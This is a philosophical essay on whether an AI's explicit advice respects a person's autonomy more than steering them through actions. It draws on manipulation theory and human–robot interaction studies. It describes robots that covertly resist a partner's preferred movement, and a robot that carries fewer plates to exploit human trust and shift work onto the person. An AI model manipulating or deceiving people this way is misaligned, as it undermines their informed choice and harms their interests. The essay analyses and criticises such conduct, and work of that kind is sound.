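# Whether Explicit Advice from an AI Respects Autonomy More Than Steering Through Actions

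## What the question asks

An AI that works with a person, whether a robot or a language model, can influence them by telling them what to do, and perhaps why, or by acting so that they change course without any advice. Many people think that advice respects a person's own reasoning and that steering them through actions does not. The comparison belongs partly to philosophy, where writers on manipulation have long argued about which kinds of influence are objectionable, and partly to robotics, where engineers already build machines that choose their movements to influence people nearby.

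Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room and have to rotate it to get it through the door. The robot does its half of the job well if it ends up facing the door, because its sensors can then pick out the exit. They do this badly when it faces back into the room, but the person prefers it to face that way. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used this task in an experiment for *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* and found that movements plus spoken commands persuaded more people than movements alone. In their pilot studies, several people wanted their own way and lost trust in a robot that would not adapt. So the robot has a reason to change the person's mind, but also a reason to be careful about how it does so.

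Here are four hypothetical ways the robot could try to get the person to make the door-facing turn. In *reasoned advice*, the robot says that this turn is better, explains that its sensors will otherwise miss the exit, and adds that the turn puts more of the weight on the person. In *one-sided advice*, it makes the same recommendation and gives only true reasons for it, but doesn't mention the weight. In *visible demonstration*, it silently rotates the table a few degrees while a screen on its body shows the exit coming into the camera's view, then stops and waits for the person to carry on or turn back. In *hidden resistance*, it silently pushes very slightly against the turn the person prefers, a little harder at each attempt, until they give up and go the other way, believing that the table was just awkward to move.

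Published work describes robot behavior similar to hidden resistance. In a simulation in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot began by pulling a table away from the goal. The simulated human, who trusted the robot, inferred that it put a high value on its own effort, and so worked harder. The human's total costs fell as well as the robot's, so this kind of treatment can benefit a person. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes methods that deliberately make a robot unpredictable in order to force people to comply. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that lead people to reveal their goals.

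All four cases have the same aim, and we can suppose that all four succeed, so the table goes through the door the same way each time. Any difference between them lies in how the robot got the person to agree.

### Influence, autonomy and respect

Influence is any act by one party that changes what another believes, wants or does. The term is neutral. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, use it at least as broadly, for any action by one agent that causes a change in another, and they point out that this includes all human communication, much of it beneficial. Roboticists often mean something narrower. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write that a robot influences someone when it intentionally shifts their behaviour in a way that helps the robot's own task, as when an autonomous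 car nudges into a lane so that the driver there gives way. Reasoned advice and hidden resistance both meet even this narrower definition, so classifying an act as influence is not enough to judge whether it is acceptable.

The question compares two channels, or means, of influence. Explicit advice is a statement that recommends a belief or a choice to a person and is presented as advice, with or without reasons. Steering through actions is choosing actions because of how they will change someone's behaviour, without saying so. Robots also affect people through posture and appearance, which Sagheb and colleagues call influence by design and set aside.

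A person is autonomous when they govern their choices by their own reasoning and values. The conditions for autonomy usually fall into two families, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competency conditions include rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions require that the desires someone acts on be in some sense their own. Both matter at the doorway, because a person who has not heard about the sensors lacks a fact that their reasoning could use. Even after hearing about them, the person may still care more about not walking backwards than about what the robot can see.

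Philosophers dispute nearly every detail of autonomy, including whether it applies to a person as a whole or to particular choices. An addicted smoker may be autonomous in general but have no control over smoking. Nobody loses their overall autonomy because of one turn of a table, so the question here is about local autonomy, which is autonomy over a particular choice.

Respect for reasoning concerns the influencer's conduct, which must leave the person able to weigh the considerations that bear on the choice and to act on the result. Conduct that fails to do this can still strengthen the person's autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Her autonomy may well be stronger as a result, although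 the friend did not reason with her. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that the wrong of manipulation has rather little to do with autonomy, since the victim typically still makes the choice. That argument does not seem to settle the case of hidden resistance, where the person chooses between a turn that feels natural and one that the robot has secretly made heavy, and would want to know about the resistance before deciding.

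### Saying something and advising someone

The phrase "words versus actions" conflates two differences. The first is whether the medium is verbal. The second is whether the act is openly advising someone or doing something else.

Speech-act theory, the study of what people do in saying things, distinguishes acts such as warning and advising from the use of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the examples of a menacing look, which can warn someone without a word, and a person who utters words to test a microphone, who has not warned, promised or advised anything. The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, counted warning, ordering, protesting and apologising among the acts that people can perform non-verbally, and someone can protest, for example, by throwing a tomato. Text can also influence people without advising them. A nutrition label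 contains no recommendation, but it may lead shoppers to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste.

| | Openly advises | Does not openly advise |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Reasoned advice, one-sided advice | A nutrition label |
| Without words | Visible demonstration | Hidden resistance |

Anyone who compares reasoned advice with hidden resistance has therefore changed two things at once, and cannot tell which of them made the difference.

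There is good evidence that people move differently when they want to tell somebody something, which gives some support for counting visible demonstration as advice. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) gave sixty online participants a grid with three possible goal squares. Some participants only had to reach the goal. Others were told that a partner would watch their moves and that their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. On trials where one route pointed to the goal more clearly than another, the showing group took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, against 1.05 for the other group. In a second experiment, where coloured tiles were either safe or carried a penalty, people who were showing wandered through the safe colours and even looped between them, taking extra steps that were useful only for informing an observer.

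Their model of this has two stages. An observer who sees a path *j* works out how probable each possible goal *R* is by Bayes' rule, from how likely someone who simply wanted *R* would be to take that path:

P(observer infers *R* | *j*) ∝ P(*j* | doing *R*) × P(*R*)

A demonstrator then picks paths according to what the observer would conclude from them:

P(show *j* | *R*) ∝ P(observer infers *R* | *j*)^α

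When α is zero, the demonstrator picks at random, and as α grows, they settle on the path that best reveals the goal. So the demonstrator chooses an action for its effect on someone else's beliefs, as the table-pulling robot in the 2019 simulation did. The formula does not require the observer to know that the display is for their benefit. Ho and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms, which are built on the assumption that the demonstrator is merely doing the task, also learned better from showing.

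A movement can therefore be informative without being advice. To be advice, it must also show an intention that the other party can recognize. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* contrasts looking at one's watch to learn the time with looking at it to let a companion know that it is time to leave. The movement is the same, but only the second look means something to the companion. In visible demonstration, the small turn, the screen and above all the pause make the robot's intention recognizable, since without the pause the robot would just be turning the table.

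Language has a real advantage over gestures as a medium. Austin held that stating, arguing and informing, as distinct from showing, cannot be done without words. The robot can show that the exit has come into view, but it cannot, by turning a table, explain that its sensors work badly at an angle or argue that this should outweigh the person's comfort.

Advice given in words can also be bad. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes observed that "do this" may be a command, which rests on the speaker's will, or counsel, his word for advice. The reasons for counsel come from the hearer's benefit, and the hearer can never be obliged to follow it. Hobbes also thought that a counsellor should make the consequences of an action evident, so that the hearer is truly informed. One-sided advice has the form of counsel but does not do this. It can succeed because, as Hobbes put it, a counsellor "pretendeth only (whatsoever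 he intendeth)" the hearer's good. People assume that advice is meant to benefit them, and an adviser with other aims can rely on that.

### What counts as manipulation

The usual worry about steering is that it is manipulation, which is roughly influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation works through trickery, pressure or bypassing reasoning. Most accounts fall into one of these three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for each.

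Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. The textbook example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink, though it probably never worked that well. Open nagging is a problem for these accounts. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times is hiding nothing, and the parent can think about the request as long as they like, yet most of us would call this manipulative. Some philosophers reply by tying manipulation to hidden influence, others to influence that fails to track reasons.

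Trickery accounts start from cases like that of Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The trick need not involve a falsehood. Robert Noggle's version covers any attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, and he counts paying too much attention to something less relevant as one way of falling short. His account would cover one-sided advice if the robot leaves out the weight to keep the person from thinking about it. But trickery accounts have difficulty with emotional blackmail, because a friend who threatens to sulk may be sincere, and the person who gives in may believe nothing false.

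Pressure accounts easily explain the case of the friend. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. Pure misdirection is a counterexample to pressure accounts, because it manipulates people without pressuring them. Most writers who defend these accounts would accept that, since they claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

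No definition of manipulation is generally accepted. Joel Rudinow's definition requires either deception or the exploitation of weakness, which covers more of the examples but does not explain why the two belong together. Felicia Ackerman argued that no single feature is necessary or sufficient, and Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an act can have to different degrees. Anne Barnhill makes the most practical suggestion, that for many purposes it is enough to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem.

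Hidden resistance has several such features. It makes the turn the person wants harder, lets them believe the table is causing the difficulty, and depends on their not noticing. It is manipulation on practically any account, which makes it a vivid example but a poor test, because one cannot tell how much of what is wrong with it comes from the robot's use of an action. A robot that announced "I am going to push against that turn" would still apply pressure, but it would not be deceiving the person.

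### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong claim is that explicit advice *always* respects a person's reasoning more than steering them to the same choice through actions does, and the weak claim is that it *usually* does.

A single counterexample would refute the strong form. The obvious candidate compares one-sided advice with visible demonstration. Someone given the advice hears only what favours the robot's turn, while someone given the demonstration sees the exit appear on the screen, has probably felt some of the extra weight in their own hands, and can turn back. A defender could fairly answer that visible demonstration is not steering by the definitions above, because the robot makes its purpose plain. But then respect for autonomy depends on advising openly rather than on using words, and the defender still has to explain why one-sided advice, which is also openly advice,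 should respect autonomy more than every unannounced action does. For example, if the robot silently switches on a lamp over the doorway so that the person notices a step on their preferred side, it steers them without saying so but also leaves them better informed.

The weak form is harder to refute or establish. "Usually" depends on which advisers and tasks are meant, and on what people do with advice, since they may follow it without thinking or ignore it. The claim could be true for two reasons. Something about advice itself might favour a person's reasoning, for instance that only words can state a reason. Or advice might merely tend to come with openness, accuracy and an easy way to refuse, though an action can have all of these and advice can lack them. The two explanations have different implications for the robot's design. If the first is correct, the robot should speak whenever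 it can. If the second is correct, a silent robot that shows its purpose and waits may do just as well as a talking one.

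## The argument that advice respects reasoning more than actions do

The case for speaking goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. Cholbi (2016) points out that some of Mill's remarks rule out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to behave well, but permit reasoning, persuading and entreating. On that reading, what matters is how one person moves another, and not only whether they interfere. Applied to advice and steering, the argument has five premises:

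1. Advice shows itself as an attempt to influence the hearer.
2. Advice has a content that the hearer can judge to be true or false.
3. The hearer can question advice and decline it, and declining leaves their options as they were.
4. The hearer can hold the adviser to what the adviser said.
5. Steering through actions has none of these properties.

So advice respects a person's reasoning more than steering through actions does.

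The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that influence with these properties respects reasoning more than influence without them. For the strong claim, the first four premises have to be true of all advice and the fifth of all steering. For the weak claim, they only have to be true in the usual cases. The premises fit the two extreme cases at the doorway very well, since reasoned advice has all four properties and hidden resistance has none.

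### Influence that works by being recognised

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, asked how telling someone something differs from getting them to think it. Suppose a man leaves somebody else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan would fail if the detective understood it. To tell people something, one must at least intend them to recognise what one is trying to do.

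Someone can openly intend to make another person believe something without telling them it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he is showing her this, not telling her. Grice explains the difference with a photograph and a drawing. A photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious whether someone showed it to him or he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would affect him differently depending on whether he thought someone was trying to inform him or just doodling. Grice concluded that a person means something by an act when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience *by means of* the audience's recognition of that intention.

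Grice then added that the recognised intention must be "for the audience a reason and not merely a cause". His example is a man who can't help blushing whenever he recognises a special grunt as a request to blush. Recognition produces the effect, but Grice denied that the grunt would mean anything, because the man can't control his blushing. This restriction is probably the best support for the first premise. Advice that works in Grice's way has to go through the hearer's own decision, while a person who recognised hidden resistance would probably put the table down and complain.

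But Grice's account also covers actions. He contrasts a policeman who stops a car by waving with one who stops it by standing in its way. A host who wants a greedy visitor to leave could throw a pound note out of the window, which works whether or not the visitor sees the purpose. If the host instead pointed to the door or gave the visitor a little push, Grice thought the action might well mean something, because the host would be relying on the visitor to understand. By the same test, a robot that tugs the table once and waits may be making a request. If it keeps leaning on the table, it is more like the policeman standing in the car's way.

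Visible demonstration depends only partly on the person recognising the robot's intention. The pause works like a wave, since the person has to see that the robot is waiting for them, but the screen, like the photograph, shows the exit whatever the person thinks the robot is trying to do. The screen's independence from intention doesn't seem to be a defect, because Mr X can study the photograph for himself, whereas with the drawing he has to decide whether to take somebody's word. So people sometimes have more to reason with when the influence doesn't depend on recognising an intention, and the first premise can't show on its own that advice is more respectful.

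Advice can also hide what the adviser wants, or why they want it. Grice held that only a speaker's primary intention affects what they mean, so if someone gives a man information to get him to do something, what they want him to do is not part of the meaning. An outright recommendation is more open, because the speaker wants the hearer to see which action they favour, but it can still hide their reason for favouring it. If an AI assistant recommended a hotel because its makers earned a commission, the user could see which hotel it favoured without learning about the commission.

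### Having something to judge

Reasoned advice gives the person at the doorway several claims to check, about the sensors, the weight and which turn is better, and any of them could be false. A push can produce a false belief, for example that the table is awkward to move, but it contains no statement for the person to examine and reject.

People can accept advice without judging its content, even when they could have judged it. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, quotes a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A gets B to adopt it, A does this only by giving B reasons for it, B adopts it on the basis of recognising some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. Advice that contains excellent reasons can fail this definition because the hearer gave in out of tiredness. McKenna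 also doubts that people give reasons only by stating them, since a nearly wordless film about factory farming seems to give its audience moral reasons.

Bare commands are a counterexample to the second premise. "Turn it clockwise" is neither true nor false, and it gives no reason for turning the table. Yet the spoken commands in the table-carrying experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues helped persuade people, so words can persuade without offering a claim to assess. The philosopher Edward Hinchman says in a note to *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that telling a friend *to* be kinder is a command, not testimony, and may or may not be advice.

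"You should turn it clockwise" is an intermediate case. It could be wrong, so it has the right kind of content, but a person who can't see the door can judge it only by judging the adviser. Much ordinary advice is like this.

### Advice as an invitation

Hinchman thinks that accepting such advice can be reasonable. His companion paper, *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), distinguishes two ways to give someone a reason to believe something. You can influence the evidence available to them, for instance by asserting something in their hearing, or you can tell them, which invites their trust. A woman who tells a man that it is noon intends him to gain a reason to believe it simply by recognising that she is offering him one. He doesn't need a theory of how reliable she is. The reason is only *prima facie*, so other facts can defeat it, such as his having seen her bang her watch against a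 lamp post.

Hinchman supports this view by comparing two cases. If the man understands her but doesn't regard himself as having been given any reason, she can feel slighted. If he merely overheard her telling somebody else the time, he can ignore it without necessarily slighting her. The words and the facts are the same in both cases, but according to Hinchman, in the first case she invited him to trust her and he turned her down.

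This supports the third premise well, because people can decline invitations. On Hinchman's account, a woman whose hearer understands but distrusts her has still told him something, although her act has not achieved its aim. *Advising as Inviting to Trust* extends the idea to practical matters. An adviser whose hearer sees no reason to do what she recommends can reason with him, or she can use threats, flattery and other incentives. A threat, unlike advice by itself, changes what will happen if he refuses.

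Advice is still harder to decline when refusing would give offence, as it was for the patient whose doctor would be upset. Advice from a robot may be easier to decline because fewer people will worry about hurting its feelings, although its designers could remove this advantage by giving it a voice that sounds disappointed.

The robot at the doorway raises a different problem because it is holding half the table. It can leave the person's options alone while it talks, then start pushing once they say no. So whether declining leaves the person's options unchanged depends on what the adviser does afterwards, not on how it words the advice.

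This account is also in tension with the second premise. If telling gives people a reason that doesn't come from evidence, then the better it works, the less they need to examine what they heard. Hinchman answers that trust is itself a use of reason, one that assesses persons instead of principles. He thinks it is reasonable by default to trust an adviser if there is evidence that her motives are not purely selfish, unless there is also evidence that she is untrustworthy. Some advice is itself evidence of untrustworthiness, as when a near-stranger's advice presumes an intimate knowledge of someone's daily rhythms. A language model that gave a new user such advice would be suspect for the same reason. One-sided advice is a subtler problem, because the weight, which the robot leaves out, is the fact most likely to make the person wonder whose interests the advice serves.

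In *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, Hinchman and Westlund (2023) ask how people can govern themselves while letting others guide them. They argue that trust is compatible with autonomy as long as the person responds appropriately to signs that the other party is untrustworthy. They discuss young people radicalised by online recruiters for ISIS. The recruiters challenged the young people's beliefs and drew them into long exchanges of reasons, so in one sense the whole process worked through argument. But it also turned them against family and friends and undermined their ability to notice warning signs, until they trusted only the recruiters. This seems to me a better counterexample to the strong claim than any bare command, because the recruiters gave plenty of reasons and exploited their victims' openness to reasons.

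They conclude that a trustworthy adviser has to take some responsibility for whether the other person can spot evidence against trusting the adviser. At the doorway, this would mean that the robot mentions, without being asked, that the turn suits its sensors and puts more load on the person's side.

### Holding the adviser to it

A guest can learn that there is beer in your fridge because you tell them, or because they see you walk to the fridge, obviously to get another beer. Both give the guest a reason to believe it, but you take responsibility for the belief only when you tell them. The example comes from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Exchange of Words*, by the philosopher Richard Moran. In the earlier *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran argued that a speaker who explicitly tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what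 makes the utterance a reason to believe it.

According to Hinchman, the speaker's responsibility means that if someone challenges the guest's belief, the guest can go back to the speaker and demand a reason for it. A speaker who has none can be criticized for misleading the guest, not just for being wrong. An onlooker who drew the wrong conclusion from watching someone walk to the fridge has no such complaint.

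The reviewer objects that Moran overstates the contrast. Many philosophers use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, and on that usage a speaker's assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence. The fourth premise can survive this objection because it requires only that the hearer can hold the speaker to account. A bigger threat to the premise is Hinchman's observation that a speaker can assert what they want someone to believe, yet avoid having to answer for it by preventing that person from taking it as something they were told.

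Philosophers dispute whether an AI can take responsibility in this way. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), classify what machines produce as "quasi-testimony", partly because a machine lacks the moral standing of a human speaker. Philip Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) proposes treating it as proxy speech, for which law or convention makes another party responsible. A Canadian tribunal took roughly this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

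Proxy responsibility gives the hearer someone to complain to, but it doesn't distinguish advice very sharply from action, since a company may also have to pay for what its robot does with a table. Advice adds a definite claim to complain about. The passenger could quote the chatbot, while someone who gave in to hidden resistance would first have to discover that the robot had been pushing.

### When giving reasons is disrespectful

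An adviser who meets every condition so far may still be paternalistic. George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic, which roughly means interfering with their agency for their own good. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) lists three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient for this kind of paternalism. The persuader acts from distrust of the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence for their own good, conveys that distrust directly or indirectly, and intrudes on their deliberation in a way that prevents them from engaging with the reasons independently.

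Tsai's main example is a father, Peter, whose daughter Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Peter thinks that she can't weigh the decision properly and that choosing philosophy would be a serious mistake. She has another month to decide, but he immediately presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and testimonials about the climate for women in each profession. He makes his aim plain and isn't open to her changing his mind.

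Peter's advice has all four properties in the argument. Claire knows what he is trying to do, can check the figures, can choose philosophy anyway and can confront him if the figures are wrong. If Tsai is right that Peter fails to respect her, these properties don't guarantee respect, which casts doubt on the unstated assumption.

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. That may defend the ideal, but it is a weaker defence of advice in general, since plenty of advisers are as one-sided and stubborn as Peter. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees with Tsai about why. Davis takes Tsai's explanation to be that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life, but thinks it is wrong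 because it goes against the person's will. If Claire had asked for the statistics, Peter would presumably not have acted against her will by supplying them. But the same would be true of a silent act she had asked for, such as hiding her phone until she had read them, so Davis's explanation doesn't favour advice over actions.

Galley argues that each condition is a matter of degree. Some distrust is unavoidable, because nobody would bother to persuade a person they trusted to have found every relevant fact already, and it would be harmless if Peter merely suspected that Claire had missed one article. He could have conveyed his distrust more humbly, by hedging and acknowledging that the decision was hers. The intrusion would also be less objectionable if he had been willing to hear her reasons. Galley says that a persuader who is unwilling to do so gives off an "authoritative air" and treats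 the other person as someone who only receives reasons. This seems the most useful of the replies, because it identifies something Peter could change. It also sets a higher standard for an AI adviser than the third premise does, because letting a user object is not enough if no objection could alter the recommendation.

Tsai's argument shows that advice can be disrespectful, but not that steering would have been better. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai gives the example of someone who secretly replaces the cardigan in their spouse's suitcase with a blazer, thinking it more suitable for a job interview. Saying "wear the blazer" might have sounded condescending. The swap expresses the same distrust, and it also takes over the decision and leaves the spouse no chance to object before reaching the airport. Galley goes further and argues that it can be paternalistic to avoid persuading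 someone because one thinks them incapable of following the reasons. In his example, David, a professor, meets a pregnant waitress who opposes vaccines and decides that arguing with her would be a lost cause. A robot that pushed on the table because it calculated that its partner was unlikely to follow an explanation would be treating that person in much the same way.

Tsai's chapter also distinguishes between paternalism from institutions, which he thinks usually offends people by limiting their choices, and paternalism from friends and relatives, which offends them by underrating their competence. One reason is that the second kind is aimed at a particular person. An official who says that Americans should save more money insults nobody in particular, but an in-law who tells you to save more might insult you. A warning that an AI system shows every user resembles the official's remark.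 Advice based on one user's spending is closer to the in-law's, but the AI lacks the shared history and mutual trust that Tsai thinks can excuse an in-law.

The difficulty is worse when the subject is politics. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, but take pride in having reasoned their way to them. On this view, a persuader is insensitive if they ignore the personal reasons, uncivil if they bring them up, and manipulative if they quietly work around them. Marshall thinks other considerations can outweigh this disrespect and suggests that fully informed consent might remove it. The argument applies to a language model that discusses immigration with its users, but hardly applies to carrying furniture.

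### Lies, misleading truths and packed bags

If words have a special moral status, it should matter whether someone produces a false belief by speaking or by acting. In his lectures on ethics, Kant described a man who packs his luggage so that others will conclude he is going on a journey. Kant did not count this as a lie, because the man has declared nothing to the onlookers and they have no right to demand a declaration.

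Most of the modern debate concerns an intermediate case, in which someone misleads by saying something true. This debate relies on Grice's later work on what speakers imply without saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding that they did not mean it, but can't cancel the statement itself that way. Jonathan Adler's *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997) gives one reason to think misleading is less wrong than lying. The hearer has to infer the falsehood, and rational people are responsible for their own inferences.

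In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul denies that misleading is generally better than lying. In her best-known example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully says he didn't. It is hard to believe that lying would have been any worse. Saul allows for exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms, and thinks that a preference for misleading can reveal something about a speaker's character.

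Jonathan Webber's *Liar!* (2013) defends the traditional ranking on different grounds. If we catch someone lying, we have reason to distrust both what they say and what they imply, but if we catch them misleading us, we have reason to distrust only what they imply. Webber argues that lying therefore does more damage, since people depend on one another for information. Clea Rees replied in *Better Lie!* (2014) that misleading is usually worse. A liar needs the hearer only to accept an assertion, while a misleader also needs them to cooperate by working out what the speaker must have meant, and so exploits more trust.

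Webber and Rees rank the two acts in opposite orders, but both explain the wrong by what it does to trust between speaker and hearer. The man with the luggage asks nobody to trust him. This fits Hinchman's view that telling is an invitation to trust, and David Simpson's account, which Hinchman cites, of lying as a betrayal that exploits a trust relation. If these accounts are right, they only partly support the argument. An adviser takes on obligations by addressing someone that a silent agent doesn't have, so steering lacks both the form of respect involved in honest advice and the form of betrayal involved in dishonest advice. One-sided advice at the doorway is open to the charge of betrayal, while visible demonstration is not, provided that the picture on the screen is genuine.

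### The premises that survive

After these objections, a defender could still put forward the following versions:

1. Advice shows which belief or choice the adviser favours, though not always why. Gestures can do this too.
2. Advice gives the hearer something to judge if it states reasons. An unsupported recommendation leaves them to judge the adviser, and a bare command may leave them with nothing.
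3. The hearer can question and decline advice if the adviser will listen to objections and won't penalise a refusal.
4. Someone answers for what the adviser said. When the adviser is an AI, this may have to be the company behind it.
5. *Covert* steering conceals its aim and leaves the person without a statement to challenge.

These premises support the narrower conclusion that candid advice with reasons respects a person more than covert steering does, at least when the person is willing to hear the advice. They don't support the strong claim, since one-sided advice can fail in several ways. The fifth premise has changed the most. It originally covered every silent act, including the helpful lamp over the doorway.

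## How an AI steers people through its actions

A silent action can change what someone does in at least three ways. It can change their options or the downsides of each one, what they conclude from what they see, and, over repeated meetings, their habits. Hidden resistance at the doorway could do all three. The push makes one turn harder, the person concludes that the table is awkward, and after moving a few tables with the robot they may stop attempting that turn. The person has something different to reason about in each case, so advice may compare well with some kinds of steering and badly with others.

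### Changing the options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Joel Rudinow in which a man who isn't ill wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to a hospital, reports that he is suicidal and asks the ward to admit him. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules require her to grant the officer's request. The encyclopedia treats both the officer and the psychiatrist as victims of manipulation, though of different sorts.

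Unlike the officer, the psychiatrist wasn't acting on a false belief. She reasoned correctly from the rules, but the man had arranged things so that the rules left her only one answer. The political scientist William Riker called this "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win". He was interested in tactics such as gerrymandering and adding an amendment to a bill in order to sink it. A legislator can fully understand such an amendment and still have to vote on the bill that contains it.

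Robots can do the same thing by moving. Sagheb and colleagues describe how earlier robots chose actions that would influence people. The robot considers a manoeuvre, predicts how a self-interested person would respond, and works out how well the two moves together would serve the robot. It then picks the manoeuvre with the best result:

best action = the *a* that maximises R(*a*, *g*(*a*))

Here *g*(*a*) is the predicted response and *R* is the robot's total reward. In their driving experiments, a self-driving car lost more points the faster the human driver went, while the driver gained points for speed and lost 100 for a collision. Once the car has moved into the lane ahead, the driver can keep going and risk a crash, or slow down. A driver who slows down hasn't made a mistake, because the car has made the option they wanted very risky.

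Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. Claudia Mills distinguishes changing the external features of someone's choice from changing internal ones, such as their beliefs, and uses the word only for internal changes that are morally problematic. In her usage, the man manipulated only the officer, and the merging car is pushy but not manipulative. Anne Barnhill draws a similar distinction but counts both kinds of influence as possible forms of manipulation. In her view, manipulation can change a person's attitudes directly or by changing their options or situation.

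Emotional blackmail shows why it is hard to separate external influence from internal influence. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless his friend does what he wants changes her options, because she can no longer do as she likes and keep him as a friend. Iago, by contrast, drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Under Mills's test, the threat seems to count as external and the handkerchief as internal. Yet the threat interferes with the friend's mind at least as directly as the handkerchief interferes with Othello's.

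A robot's actions are especially hard to classify as changing either a person's options or their beliefs, because people draw conclusions from whatever they notice a robot doing to their situation. Hidden resistance from a robot, for example, changes both at once. It seems better to assess an action's effects on options and beliefs separately than to put the whole action in one category.

Even if a robot can't avoid changing people's options, since it will sometimes be in the way, that doesn't excuse every change it chooses to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to answer a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive influences on people's choices. A man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

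An AI can change a person's options without pushing them towards a particular choice. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues studied a robot that cooks with a person but doesn't know which meal the person is making. Recipes overlap, so watching someone mix batter won't reveal whether they want pancakes or muffins. For each situation it could create, the robot predicts what the person would do next under each possible goal and adds up how much those predictions differ. It favours situations with a high total, as long as the cooking still progresses. For instance, if the robot mixed the batter itself, the person would have to reach for either a pan or a muffin tin, which would reveal what they were making.

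This method identified goals earlier and more accurately than the older methods the researchers compared it with. The person still chooses the meal but doesn't choose whether to tell the robot. The researchers defend this partly by arguing that answering many questions would be a burden. They also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where it helped a robot catch a human-controlled player sooner, so the method doesn't guarantee that the person benefits.

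### Changing what the person concludes

People treat a robot's behaviour as evidence about the robot. The usual model assumes that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each action, like the observer in Ho and colleagues' model. Those beliefs may be about how much the robot can carry, not only about its goal.

Suppose someone sends a robot to the kitchen for two plates and thinks it equally likely that it can carry two or only one. They also think that a robot able to carry two would return with only one plate one time in ten. If the robot returns with one plate, the probability that it can't carry two rises from 50% to about 91%, since 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91. This conclusion could be wrong because the one-in-ten estimate assumes that the robot isn't bringing one plate to influence what the person thinks it can do.

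In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh analyse a two-trip version of this example. The robot and the person each get a point for every plate on the table at the end. On each trip, each loses points equal to the square of the number of plates they carry, multiplied by a weight for how much they mind carrying them. The robot's weight is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. When the robot brings a single plate, a trusting person infers that its weight is between 1/3 and 1, because below 1/3 a second plate would be worth the effort. If they had no idea of the weight beforehand, they now estimate it at 2/3 on average, more than three times the true figure, so they carry the next two plates themselves.

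| The person | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's real costs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusts the robot | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Is wary, but has no idea of the robot's costs | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Is wary, and fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

The robot gains 0.4 points from the trick, the person loses 2, and one fewer plate is left on the table. A wary person understands that the robot may be acting to influence them. With no other information, they lower their estimate from 2/3 to 4/7 but still carry two plates. Wariness protects only someone who already has good reason to think that the robot finds carrying easy.

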